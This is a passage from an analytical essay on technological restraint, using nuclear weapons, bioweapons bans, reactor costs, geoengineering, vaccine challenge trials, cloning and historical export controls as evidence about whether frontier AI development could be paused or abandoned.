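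South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990. Sweden showed restraint in the strict sense, since it gave up its plans in the 1960s despite having the scientists, the industry and a powerful neighbour to fear. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop, and it could threaten to withdraw military protection if they refused. Libya surrendered its equipment in 2003 in the hope of ending its isolation. Iraq was forced to stop. Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and international inspectors dismantled its programme after the Gulf War of 1991.

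Most states have also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the weapon from anyone else.

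Barnett and colleagues could fairly draw the opposite conclusion from the same history, that restraint limited who had the bomb but never prevented the bomb itself. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the United States exploded a bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. Between those two tests, governments seriously discussed handing the technology to an international organisation. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed at the United Nations, and one of the works in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. No country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon has since given up its arsenal.

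The record is more encouraging about whether a weapon will spread than about whether anyone will build it. A prediction in 1940 that a nuclear weapon would exist within a decade would have been right, but a prediction in 1963 that every capable country would soon own one would have been badly wrong. For frontier AI, whether anyone will build it matters more, since a single determined developer could keep improving the most advanced models while everyone else held back.

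The nuclear powers did not, however, build everything they could. Nobody has exploded a bigger bomb than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The nuclear powers kept refining their weapons but stopped competing to build bigger ones. Stopping was easier for them than ending frontier AI development would be, because a bigger bomb was of little use to them.

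### One ban that held and one that failed

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies were close to having them. A Chinese manufacturer had offered one for sale at arms fairs that year, and the US Army was developing a portable laser that could damage eyes as well as sensors. The Pentagon cancelled the American laser that autumn, and China later stopped making its own. More than 100 states have joined the ban, and there is no good evidence that any army has since used such weapons systematically.

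The ban on blinding lasers is a better example of restraint than any of the five cancelled weapons, because the lasers worked and governments acted before their use had spread. Governments gave up very little by agreeing to it. Soldiers may still shoot the enemies they are forbidden to blind, and armies may still use lasers to guide bombs, measure distances or dazzle people temporarily, even if these lasers sometimes blind someone by accident.

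The ban on biological weapons required more of states, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the superpowers signed a convention that forbade states to develop, produce or keep such weapons. Within about two years the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that used civilian medical research as cover for a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

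The convention had no inspectors, and the same equipment could make vaccines or weapons, so a government could cheat for years. Yet the United States did not restart its own offensive programme when it learned that a rival had cheated. It had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so the cheating did not force it to follow, although Dafoe's account of military competition might suggest that it would.

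A ban on frontier AI would be harder to keep than the ban on blinding lasers, because countries would be giving up much more. Hatz reports that critics of comparing AI with nuclear weapons also point out that AI is digital and hard to detect. Biological research is similarly hard to detect, although the largest AI data centres are much harder to hide than a laboratory.

### Can people uninvent the bomb?

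In 1995, MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argued that a society could partly "uninvent" the nuclear bomb, contrary to the common view that governments would still know how to make more after giving up their weapons. Designing a bomb, in their account, takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, like how to ride a bicycle. If designers stopped working for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill would be lost as they died. Their successors would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents.

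They first point out that physicists badly underestimated the work of building the first atomic bomb. The first plan for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer programs could not replace human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling fast. Many designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress their own importance. MacKenzie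 and Spinardi acknowledge this, so they also looked at how the bomb spread.

The Soviet Union took four years to copy an American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, even though it had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Britain took five years to copy the same bomb, with help from scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq bought much of its equipment from Western companies but still had no bomb in 1991, after more than a decade of work.

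These delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because other problems also slowed the work. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, and the Israeli raid destroyed Iraq's reactor. The first nuclear tests by countries other than the United States also all seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against the strongest form of their view. If bomb-making depended wholly on skills that only earlier designers could pass on, newcomers should have failed more often.

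They concede three further limits. People now know a bomb is possible, so they would not spend years wondering whether to try. They could learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power and other industries. And a government or group that wanted only a crude weapon might need less expertise than the large state programmes did.

Events since 1995 give some support to both sides. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but its laboratories still assess the arsenal every year using computer simulations and experiments. In the 2000s they found that they could no longer make a classified material for one of their warheads, because they had kept few records of the process and most of the experienced staff had left. Making it again took several years and tens of millions of dollars. The laboratories had lost the skill within about a decade of disuse, much faster than two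 generations, but a wealthy government could recover it.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, puts less weight on the designers alone, because a weapons programme also needs factories, money, new recruits and political support. He argues that disarmament lasts longer the more of these a country dismantles, but accepts that no process can guarantee that it will last. A state that made rebuilding its weapons a national priority, whatever the time and cost, could probably do it.

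### Software that anyone can copy

The idea carries over poorly to AI models that already exist. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can write down and copy by impersonal means, including computer files. A trained AI model is such a file, made up mainly of weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without knowing how to train one. A spy who copied the weights would therefore be handing over a working model, while Soviet engineers still had to build a bomb from the description Fuchs gave them.

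If a model's weights are public, a ban could discourage people from using it but could hardly remove every copy. Its developers' retirement would not make the model harder to run either.

Tacit knowledge matters more for building the next model. Engineers who train the largest models learn from experience which problems will ruin a costly run, and companies do not publish all of this knowledge. Chip factories depend even more on experienced staff. If companies disbanded their teams for twenty years, new teams would probably repeat many old mistakes. Secrecy is therefore more useful than it first appears. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. The Soviet experience supports Ord on the leaks, but also shows that a rival may need years to turn a stolen idea into something that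 works.

Still, a team that resumed frontier work after a long break would have advantages that bomb designers would lack. It would know that large models work, and it could recruit from the rest of the software industry. It could also use the old models, which can already write code, to help rediscover what the retired engineers had not written down.

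## Why do societies hold back valuable civilian technologies?

Most of the weapons that governments cancelled would have been of little use to them. In her essay on slowing AI, Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, argues that people make real choices even about technologies they have good reason to want, and that the economic forces acting on those choices are "feebler than commonly thought".

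One of Grace's examples is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. Grace got the dates from a conversation with a colleague, and her account leaves out the technical obstacle that penicillin broke down easily. Chemists who tried to purify it in the early 1930s gave up. Nobody objected to the drug, so this was neglect rather than restraint. Still, people put little effort into developing it for a decade, despite an enormous need.

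Grace's list also includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, after several children in an earlier trial developed rheumatic fever. The ban was a case of restraint, but the death toll greatly overstates the harm it did, because no strep A vaccine is on sale even two decades after the ban ended.

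### Putting a price on restraint

AI Impacts has tried to estimate what societies lose through such restraint. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger wrote three case studies: *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) on nuclear power, a companion study with the same title on solar geoengineering, and *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023). Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, in this case with fine particles injected into the stratosphere. In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which is quicker than waiting for people to catch the disease.

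| Technology | Heninger's estimate of the value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Billions to tens of billions of dollars and thousands to tens of thousands of lives a year, in some countries | Bans and costly safety rules |
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition to research and experiments |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives in total | Ethical review |

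The nuclear estimate for the United States supposes that, under better regulation, reactors could generate electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. The country generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If reactors took over a fifth of that from coal, the direct saving would be

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. But coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so the reactors would have to replace all of it to have these effects. If they replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would almost disappear, and they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

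The geoengineering estimate is mostly a forecast of future damage from climate change. Heninger puts the direct cost of preventing that damage at only $1–10 billion a year. He considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but he also says countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, points out that the particles could disrupt rainfall and damage the ozone layer, and would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. A country that released them might also be blamed for late monsoons.

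Heninger assumes that researchers could have started a challenge trial in July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna began the final trials of their vaccines, and finished it in two months instead of four. But he also says that preparing a challenge trial usually takes 12 to 18 months, and at best about eight, and in July 2020 scientists had known about the virus for only about six months.

He then spreads the pandemic's estimated cost to the United States, $10–22 trillion, evenly over 25 months, which makes saving two months worth $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. When he instead compares death rates before and after vaccination, saving two months is worth only about 20,000 lives. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate study that estimated the time saved at one to eight months and the benefit at about 720,000 years of life per month. The lost value was probably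 large, but it is uncertain by more than a factor of five.

### Norms, scientists, accidents and blame

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from the three cases. He gives most weight to social norms, especially where enforceable rules support them. He thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the FDA, it would have faced much worse than a fine. Doctors would have shunned it, and it might not have survived. Similarly, an oil executive who paid to cool the planet to protect the oil market would be seen as a villain.

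Norms of this kind are usually local. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, when 94% of voters rejected a plan for new reactors. Neighboring France was generating about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power when Heninger wrote.

Scientific communities cross borders, and they have the most control over a technology while it is still an idea. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo before 2006, and only one or two papers on it appeared each year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay arguing for research on geoengineering. By 2009 more than 50 papers appeared each year.

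Outdoor experiments have been much harder to start. Heninger found two attempts to test stratospheric particles between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, the United Nations' climate panel did not recommend experiments, and public funders tended to follow their advice. When researchers proposed an experiment, environmental groups lobbied governments and advisory committees to refuse it. Korzekwa points out that this opposition is circular, because opponents object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe but also oppose the experiments that could provide the evidence.

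That restraint has since loosened in some places and tightened in others. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. Florida banned geoengineering the same year. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) calls the European Union's approach mixed. The EU has adopted rules for certifying the removal of carbon dioxide from the air, but its scientific advisers want a moratorium on using particles to reflect sunlight. In September 2025 more than 40 experts warned that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous. Even so, *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reported that more scientists were becoming willing to consider it.

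Accidents and scandals also shape opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Chernobyl and Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for forty years. The number of deaths does not explain which disasters people remember. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, while the worst dam failure killed about 200,000 people and is far less famous.

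Korzekwa cannot tell how much such events create opposition and how much they just give existing opponents a memorable example. But the timing of decisions in Italy and Germany shows that the accidents mattered there. Italy held its first referendum on nuclear power the year after Chernobyl. Germany decided to close its reactors within months of Fukushima, even though Angela Merkel's government had recently reversed an earlier plan to phase them out.

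In the United States, by contrast, protesters had stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California, by 1964, well before the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Except for two recent reactors in Georgia, every power reactor completed in the country was under construction by 1978. The accident therefore cannot have started the decline, though it made matters worse for unfinished reactors.

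Regulators are cautious for a different reason. People blame them for harm but seldom for delay. Since 1974 American researchers who want to experiment on people have generally needed approval from an institutional review board, a committee that judges whether a study is ethical. A board may become infamous if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies. But if it delays a trial and thousands of people die for lack of a vaccine, few of their families will hear of the board. Board members get little credit for discoveries, and researchers cannot appeal their decisions.

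Review boards have nevertheless approved dozens of challenge trials, for diseases such as malaria and cholera, so they slow the method rather than forbid it. During the pandemic, a campaign group called 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries who were willing to volunteer. Researchers in Britain infected their first volunteers only in 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. The American government was unwilling to set aside medical ethics to get vaccines sooner, but it did spend heavily, ordering hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

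### How American reactors became so expensive

Holding back the use of a technology can also hold back its improvement. Producers' costs normally fall as they gain experience, so a country that builds few reactors learns little, its reactors stay expensive, and it then builds even fewer. Korzekwa thinks this loop helps explain why nuclear power remains uncompetitive in many places.

The usual measure is the learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall each time total capacity doubles. According to Lang (2016), in *Nuclear power learning rates*, the American rate was 23% until about 1970 and −94% afterwards. A negative rate means that costs rise. After three doublings of capacity, the cost of a reactor would be this multiple of its starting value:

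- At the earlier rate: 0.77³ ≈ 0.46
- At the later rate: 1.94³ ≈ 7.3

The loop cannot explain the second result. If a country builds less, it learns less and costs stop falling, but this doesn't explain why they would rise. American costs rose during a period of heavy construction. Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* looks at 48 reactors that utilities started between 1967 and 1978 and finished before Three Mile Island. Costs rose by 190% over that period.

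Something else must have started the increase. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, mostly blames safety rules that changed during construction. The number of federal guides on reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it. The median cost of reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident was 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier. The figure excludes interest, so it mainly reflects extra work rather than longer borrowing. American utilities also bought dozens of different designs from competing manufacturers, so what builders learned on one often helped little with the next.

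Stricter regulation probably explains only part of the rise in American reactor costs, which grew about ninefold between reactors begun in the 1960s and those begun in the late 1970s. Heninger oversimplifies by attributing the rise mainly to regulation. MIT News describes a study of fifty years of American construction in which safety rules accounted for only some of the excess cost. Later plants of an existing design cost more than the first one, the opposite of what an experience curve predicts.

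France took a different route. After the oil crisis of 1973 its government announced a plan to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power, without a public or parliamentary debate, and the state utility built the same design again and again. Protests there were large but had much less effect than in the United States. Pielke's figures show how far the results differed, and include South Korea, where a single state-owned company also repeated one design:

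| Reactors | Construction time | Cost per kilowatt, excluding interest (2010 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960s | 40–60 months | About $1,000 |
| United States, late 1970s and after | Often 150–200 months | Up to nearly $11,000 |
| France, standard series of the late 1970s and early 1980s | 65–90 months | Rose only modestly within the series |
| South Korea, begun in 1972 | Not given | About $3,500 |
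| South Korea, begun in 1997 | About 50–58 months | $1,690 |
| South Korea, begun 2008–2013 | 72–79 months | $1,762–2,061 |

French reactor costs also rose as the country built more, though Lang's learning rate after 1970 is much less negative for France than for the United States. In a study of both countries, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) found that experience with a reactor model lowered later costs only when the same firm had managed its design and construction. South Korea is better evidence than France that reactor costs can fall.

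Both sides of the nuclear debate dispute these numbers. The Breakthrough Institute, which advocates nuclear power, concludes in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, based on 349 reactors in seven countries. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) accuse the paper of cherry-picking and of including misleading data on early demonstration reactors. Lang used the same data, so this criticism affects his work too. Demonstration reactors are small and costly, so including them at the start of a series makes the early fall in costs look steeper than it was for ordinary power stations.

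The loop more convincingly explains what happened once construction stopped. The two recent reactors in Georgia, Vogtle 3 and 4, cost about $35 billion. The US Department of Energy attributed part of the overrun to a workforce that had lost its experience during a thirty-year gap in construction, and found that Unit 4 cost less than Unit 3. France also lost skills. It began no new reactor between 1991 and 2007, and the next one, Flamanville 3, took 17 years to connect to the grid. ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025) warns that without a steady flow of orders, the industry has to train its workers from scratch each time.

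Several governments are now trying to restart reactor construction. France has six reactors of a new design on order and may order eight more, and Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that technology firms are among the main backers of a revival because they want electricity for data centres. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that officials are undermining nuclear regulation for the sake of AI.

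New nuclear policies have not yet added much to America's electricity supply. Pielke reports that output from the country's reactors was essentially flat from 2006 to 2025. China generated almost no nuclear power in the early 1990s, but by 2025 it generated 62% as much as America, and its capacity may overtake America's within a decade. An industry may take decades to recover lost skills and suppliers, even though political opposition to its technology can fade in a few years.

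### From a seven-month pause to a fifty-year ban

Biologists ended one famous pause after seven months, before it could do much damage of this kind. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Some experiments remained off limits, while others needed sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The American government issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not occur. These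 milder restrictions did not prevent a new industry from growing, and by 1982 doctors could prescribe insulin made by engineered bacteria.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Karpf recounts in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 *Wired* writers regularly told readers that human cloning was the future and that they should get used to it. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning, with 84 countries in favour, and many countries have their own bans. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a version of the method used for Dolly, but nobody has shown that a cloned human baby exists. Weak demand may be part of the reason, since most people who want children have easier ways to have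 them, and many cloned animals have died before birth or been unhealthy.

Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Many scientists condemned him, and nobody has publicly repeated the experiment. The restraint has survived one violation, but it may be weakening. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease have a stronger reason to want embryo editing than almost anyone has to want a clone.

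Law and cost held back supersonic airliners. Congress stopped paying for an American one in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil flights faster than sound over land because of their sonic booms. The British and French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mainly across the Atlantic. It returned to service the year after a fatal crash in 2000, and high costs and weak demand later ended it, although the novelist Morrison (2025), in an essay for UnHerd, writes that it retired after the crash. The ban had lasted more than fifty years when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it in June 2025. A small test aircraft built by the start-up Boom had flown faster than sound that January, but as of December 2026 no supersonic airliner is carrying passengers.

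### Who would have gained?

Korzekwa's main doubt about his cases is who could have captured the value. A technology may be worth $1 trillion to the world without strongly tempting anyone to develop it. He cannot say whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

This doubt applies well to geoengineering. Heninger considers who might pay for it. A coastal city could build sea defences for about the same money or less. The largest oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year, so the cost could consume most of their profit, and they would risk a public backlash. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year, which is at most 1% of his estimate of the global benefit. That is still a large sum, but a government could easily decide it was not worth a dispute with neighbouring countries over the weather.

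Germany's nuclear phase-out is harder to explain this way. Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from construction, and Germany had already built its reactors. It closed the last of them in April 2023, during an energy crisis. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of the reactors added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of generating electricity, did $1.8 billion of climate damage and caused about 1,100 early deaths. The benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion. No company could have collected all the value of keeping the reactors open, but a national government is supposed to care about its citizens' electricity bills and health.

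Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars in extra profit by selling a COVID-19 vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand was not changing that quickly. Governments' advance orders support Korzekwa's doubt, since earlier approval would mostly have brought forward sales that the companies were going to make anyway. However, a company that beat its rivals by two months might still have won some of their later orders.

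Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real exception to their view that valuable technologies always arrive, but they argue that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage. One generation without it is therefore weak evidence about whether people can resist a technology that brings benefits quickly. This is a fair point about cloning, since even a very talented clone would need twenty years to grow up.

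This explanation does not apply to vaccines, which would have brought benefits within months. The vaccines did arrive, so ethical review at most delayed them, and Barnett and colleagues allow for such delays. But delays have ranged from seven months for recombinant DNA to more than half a century for supersonic flight over land.

### Counting what never happened

These cases don't show how common restraint is. Maas warns on Verfassungsblog that people overlook restraint, and his warning applies to civilian technologies as well as weapons. He adds that some abandoned projects may have left no clear records, so any count is probably too low.

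Lists of restraint can also include too many cases, because the people who compile them are looking for restraint. Researchers at AI Impacts find candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching what people have written, and then choose a promising one to study. Morrison was openly arguing that society can give up a technology it has already adopted, and his list is much looser. It includes London's electric taxis of 1897, which kept breaking down and were slower than horse-drawn cabs. It also includes thalidomide and asbestos, which people gave up because they severely harmed those exposed to them. By that standard, withdrawing almost any bad product would count as restraint.

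The two biases work against each other, but nobody knows how large either is, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A fairer count would start with a list of technologies that somebody drew up before knowing what would become of them, such as Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations from 1967. Researchers could take the ones that failed to appear and ask whether each had proved impossible, had found no buyers, or could have been developed by people who chose not to. They would have to repeat the count from time to time, because decisions to hold back can be reversed. Belgium was on Heninger's 2023 list of countries phasing out nuclear power, but two years later it had dropped the phase-out.

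## Does usefulness in many fields protect a technology from abandonment?

Germany could close its nuclear reactors because it had other ways to generate electricity. The reply to the historical argument is that AI has too many uses and too few substitutes to be abandoned as well.

### How widely do people use AI?

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three marks of a general-purpose technology are wide use, continual improvement, and further inventions in the fields that use it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) tests generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, against these marks and compares it with three older inventions. The light bulb made workers more productive as it spread, but the gains stopped once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo kept improving and led firms to redesign their factories, so its gains lasted longer. The compound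 microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

The surveys they gathered show how much the measured level of use depends on the question:

| Who | What they reported | Share | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes | Used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | About 9% | 2025 |
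| Mostly large companies worldwide | Use AI in at least one business function | 72% | 2024 |
| US residents aged 18 to 64 | Have used generative AI | Nearly 40% | 2024 |
| US programmers | Use AI tools | 92% | 2023 |
| Graphic designers and illustrators | Used generative AI in their work | 69% | 2023 |
| Electricity companies | Are trying generative AI in customer service | About 33% | 2023 |

The first figure comes from a representative government survey, in which most firms are small. The second comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, whose respondents could count AI use in marketing as well as production. Both can be right if large companies use AI far more than small ones, and mainly outside their core business. Use has grown since these surveys, so AI clearly has the first mark. The growth in model capabilities that Epoch AI measures is good evidence that it has the second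 mark too.

The third mark is harder to establish, because AI has prompted plenty of inventions but in 2025 it was too early to tell how much most of them were worth. People have built coding assistants, software that connects AI models to robots, and a tool that helps operators balance an electricity grid. In field studies, call-centre staff with an AI assistant became 14% more productive, and programmers with one finished tasks almost 56% faster. But McKinsey found that more than 80% of the companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings.

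### Four kinds of protection

Wide use might protect a technology in several separate ways. The simplest is that it has many independent customers, which Apollo lacked.

Sales can also pay for the next round of improvement, as when a chipmaker spends this year's profit on next year's chips. But in *Will Government Programs Spur the Next Breakthrough?* (Issues in Science and Technology), the economist Vernon Ruttan argues that private firms underinvest in broadly useful technologies because the benefits spread so widely that whoever pays for the research captures little of them. He says most such technologies needed decades of public or private support before they became commercially viable. American aircraft makers would not commit to jet airliners until the armed forces had flown jets for more than ten years. The internet's forerunner needed about a decade of government research before it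 was built and two more decades of public support afterwards. AI companies avoid part of this problem by charging for access to their models, though competitors still learn from what they publish.

Rivals provide a further protection through the competition that Dafoe describes, since whoever stops may lose ground.

Finally, a technology may have no substitute, so anyone who gave it up would lose its benefits. Barnett and colleagues base most of their argument on this protection.

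### The substitutes test

Barnett and colleagues' test is whether a technology is irreplaceable. Nuclear power is replaceable, because people can heat their homes with coal, oil, gas or hydroelectricity. Nuclear weapons are vastly more powerful than conventional ones, so Barnett and colleagues consider them irreplaceable, and think this helps explain why many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They consider AI irreplaceable too. Since a machine could in principle perform any task, they expect a country that refused advanced AI to fall far behind the rest.

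Two of the three, Erdil and Besiroglu, had made the same comparison earlier in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than nuclear energy regulation. They reasoned that AI able to replace workers could multiply economic output and might also give its owner an overwhelming military advantage.

Erdil and Besiroglu took regulation more seriously as an obstacle than the later essay does. Training the largest models takes so much hardware that governments could find and restrict it, at least for some time. Legislators could forbid hospitals to use AI without human supervision, and courts could interpret copyright law so strictly that companies lost much of their training data. Visible failures might frighten people into acting. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that such restrictions would last, because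 training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence does not inherently need a data centre. They judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block explosive growth, which they defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. They thought widespread automation followed by such growth was about as likely as not this century.

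The nuclear comparison supports the argument less than it seems to. Most of the states that considered building nuclear weapons went without them, although no conventional weapon is as powerful. Some could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons instead. The test is therefore useful for predicting that somebody will keep an irreplaceable technology, but much less useful for predicting how many countries will.

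Even if a technology has no substitute today, one may appear later, as renewable energy did for fossil fuels. Drago argues that the more harm a technology does, the larger the market for a replacement.

Most of what AI does now could be done instead by the people who did it before. If a call centre lost an AI assistant that had raised productivity by 14%, its productivity would fall by about 12%, which would be expensive but bearable. AI is harder to replace where it does things that people could not do in a reasonable time, such as solving some long-open problems in mathematics. Barnett and colleagues are mainly talking about a future system that could do nearly everyone's job. It might well be impossible to give up once it existed, but until then its usefulness cannot keep development going unless the people funding that development believe the system is coming.

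### Three controls that failed

From the 1780s Britain tried to keep its new industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting many kinds of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu report that people smuggled out workers, machines and drawings anyway. They rely on *Damming the Flood* (1977), in which the historian Jeremy studied Board of Trade records and found the policy increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

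Hansard's record of the August 1843 debate explains some of the difficulty with the ban on exporting machinery. A customs officer named Deane had testified in 1824 that people evaded the law in "numberless instances", and he held the same view seventeen years later. Smugglers took machines out in pieces and used ordinary coastal shipping as cover. The ban also applied to old and clumsy machines while leaving out new and valuable ones. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, wrote in a text reposted by HackerNoon that insurance on machinery smuggled out of England cost 30 to 40%. For a foreign mill owner, the ban therefore worked much like a tax of about a third.

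A modern government might enforce export controls better than Britain did. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a set of notes on Jeremy's article, contrasts Britain's weak customs service, which let smugglers load heavy machinery at major ports, with the United States today, whose export rules many foreign companies obey because they fear penalties.

For printing, Barnett and colleagues cite the Catholic monarchies of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, which licensed and censored printers but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. They do not discuss a counterexample, the Ottoman Empire, whose Muslim subjects had no press for books in Turkish until the late 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about how much of the delay came from a ban and how much from weak demand and opposition by scribes. Either way, a large and powerful state did without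 one of the most useful inventions in history for centuries.

Their third case is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let the government unscramble the messages it protected. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years and that the government prosecuted developers. Prosecutors investigated the best-known developer, Phil Zimmermann, for three years because his program had spread abroad, but they never charged him. The Clipper Chip was abandoned within a few years, while the main export controls on encryption lasted until 2000. The controls failed anyway, because anyone with an internet connection could copy the software.

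In all three cases, the government that imposed the controls kept using the technology. British mills used the machines that Britain would not export, Catholic kings employed printers, and American armed forces encrypted their messages. These governments wanted to control who else had the technology and what they did with it. Their failures are good evidence that a useful technology is hard to confine, but poor evidence about what happens when those who have a technology agree to stop developing it, because nobody was trying to do that.

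The three technologies were also fairly cheap to copy, and so are AI models with public weights. Training a new frontier model costs much more.

### What many uses do to the odds

A simple calculation shows how far a large number of uses can protect a technology. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a technology has 20 uses, each with a 30% chance that people will drop it over some period, and that these chances are independent. The chance that people drop all 20 is

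0.3^20 ≈ 3.5 × 10^−11,

or about 3.5 in 100 billion. Now add a 5% chance of a common cause, a single event that ends every use at once, such as the loss of an input they all share. The chance of losing all 20 becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3^20 ≈ 5%.

The same calculation for smaller numbers of uses gives:

| Number of uses | Chance of losing them all, independent risks only | With a 5% common cause added |
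|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% |
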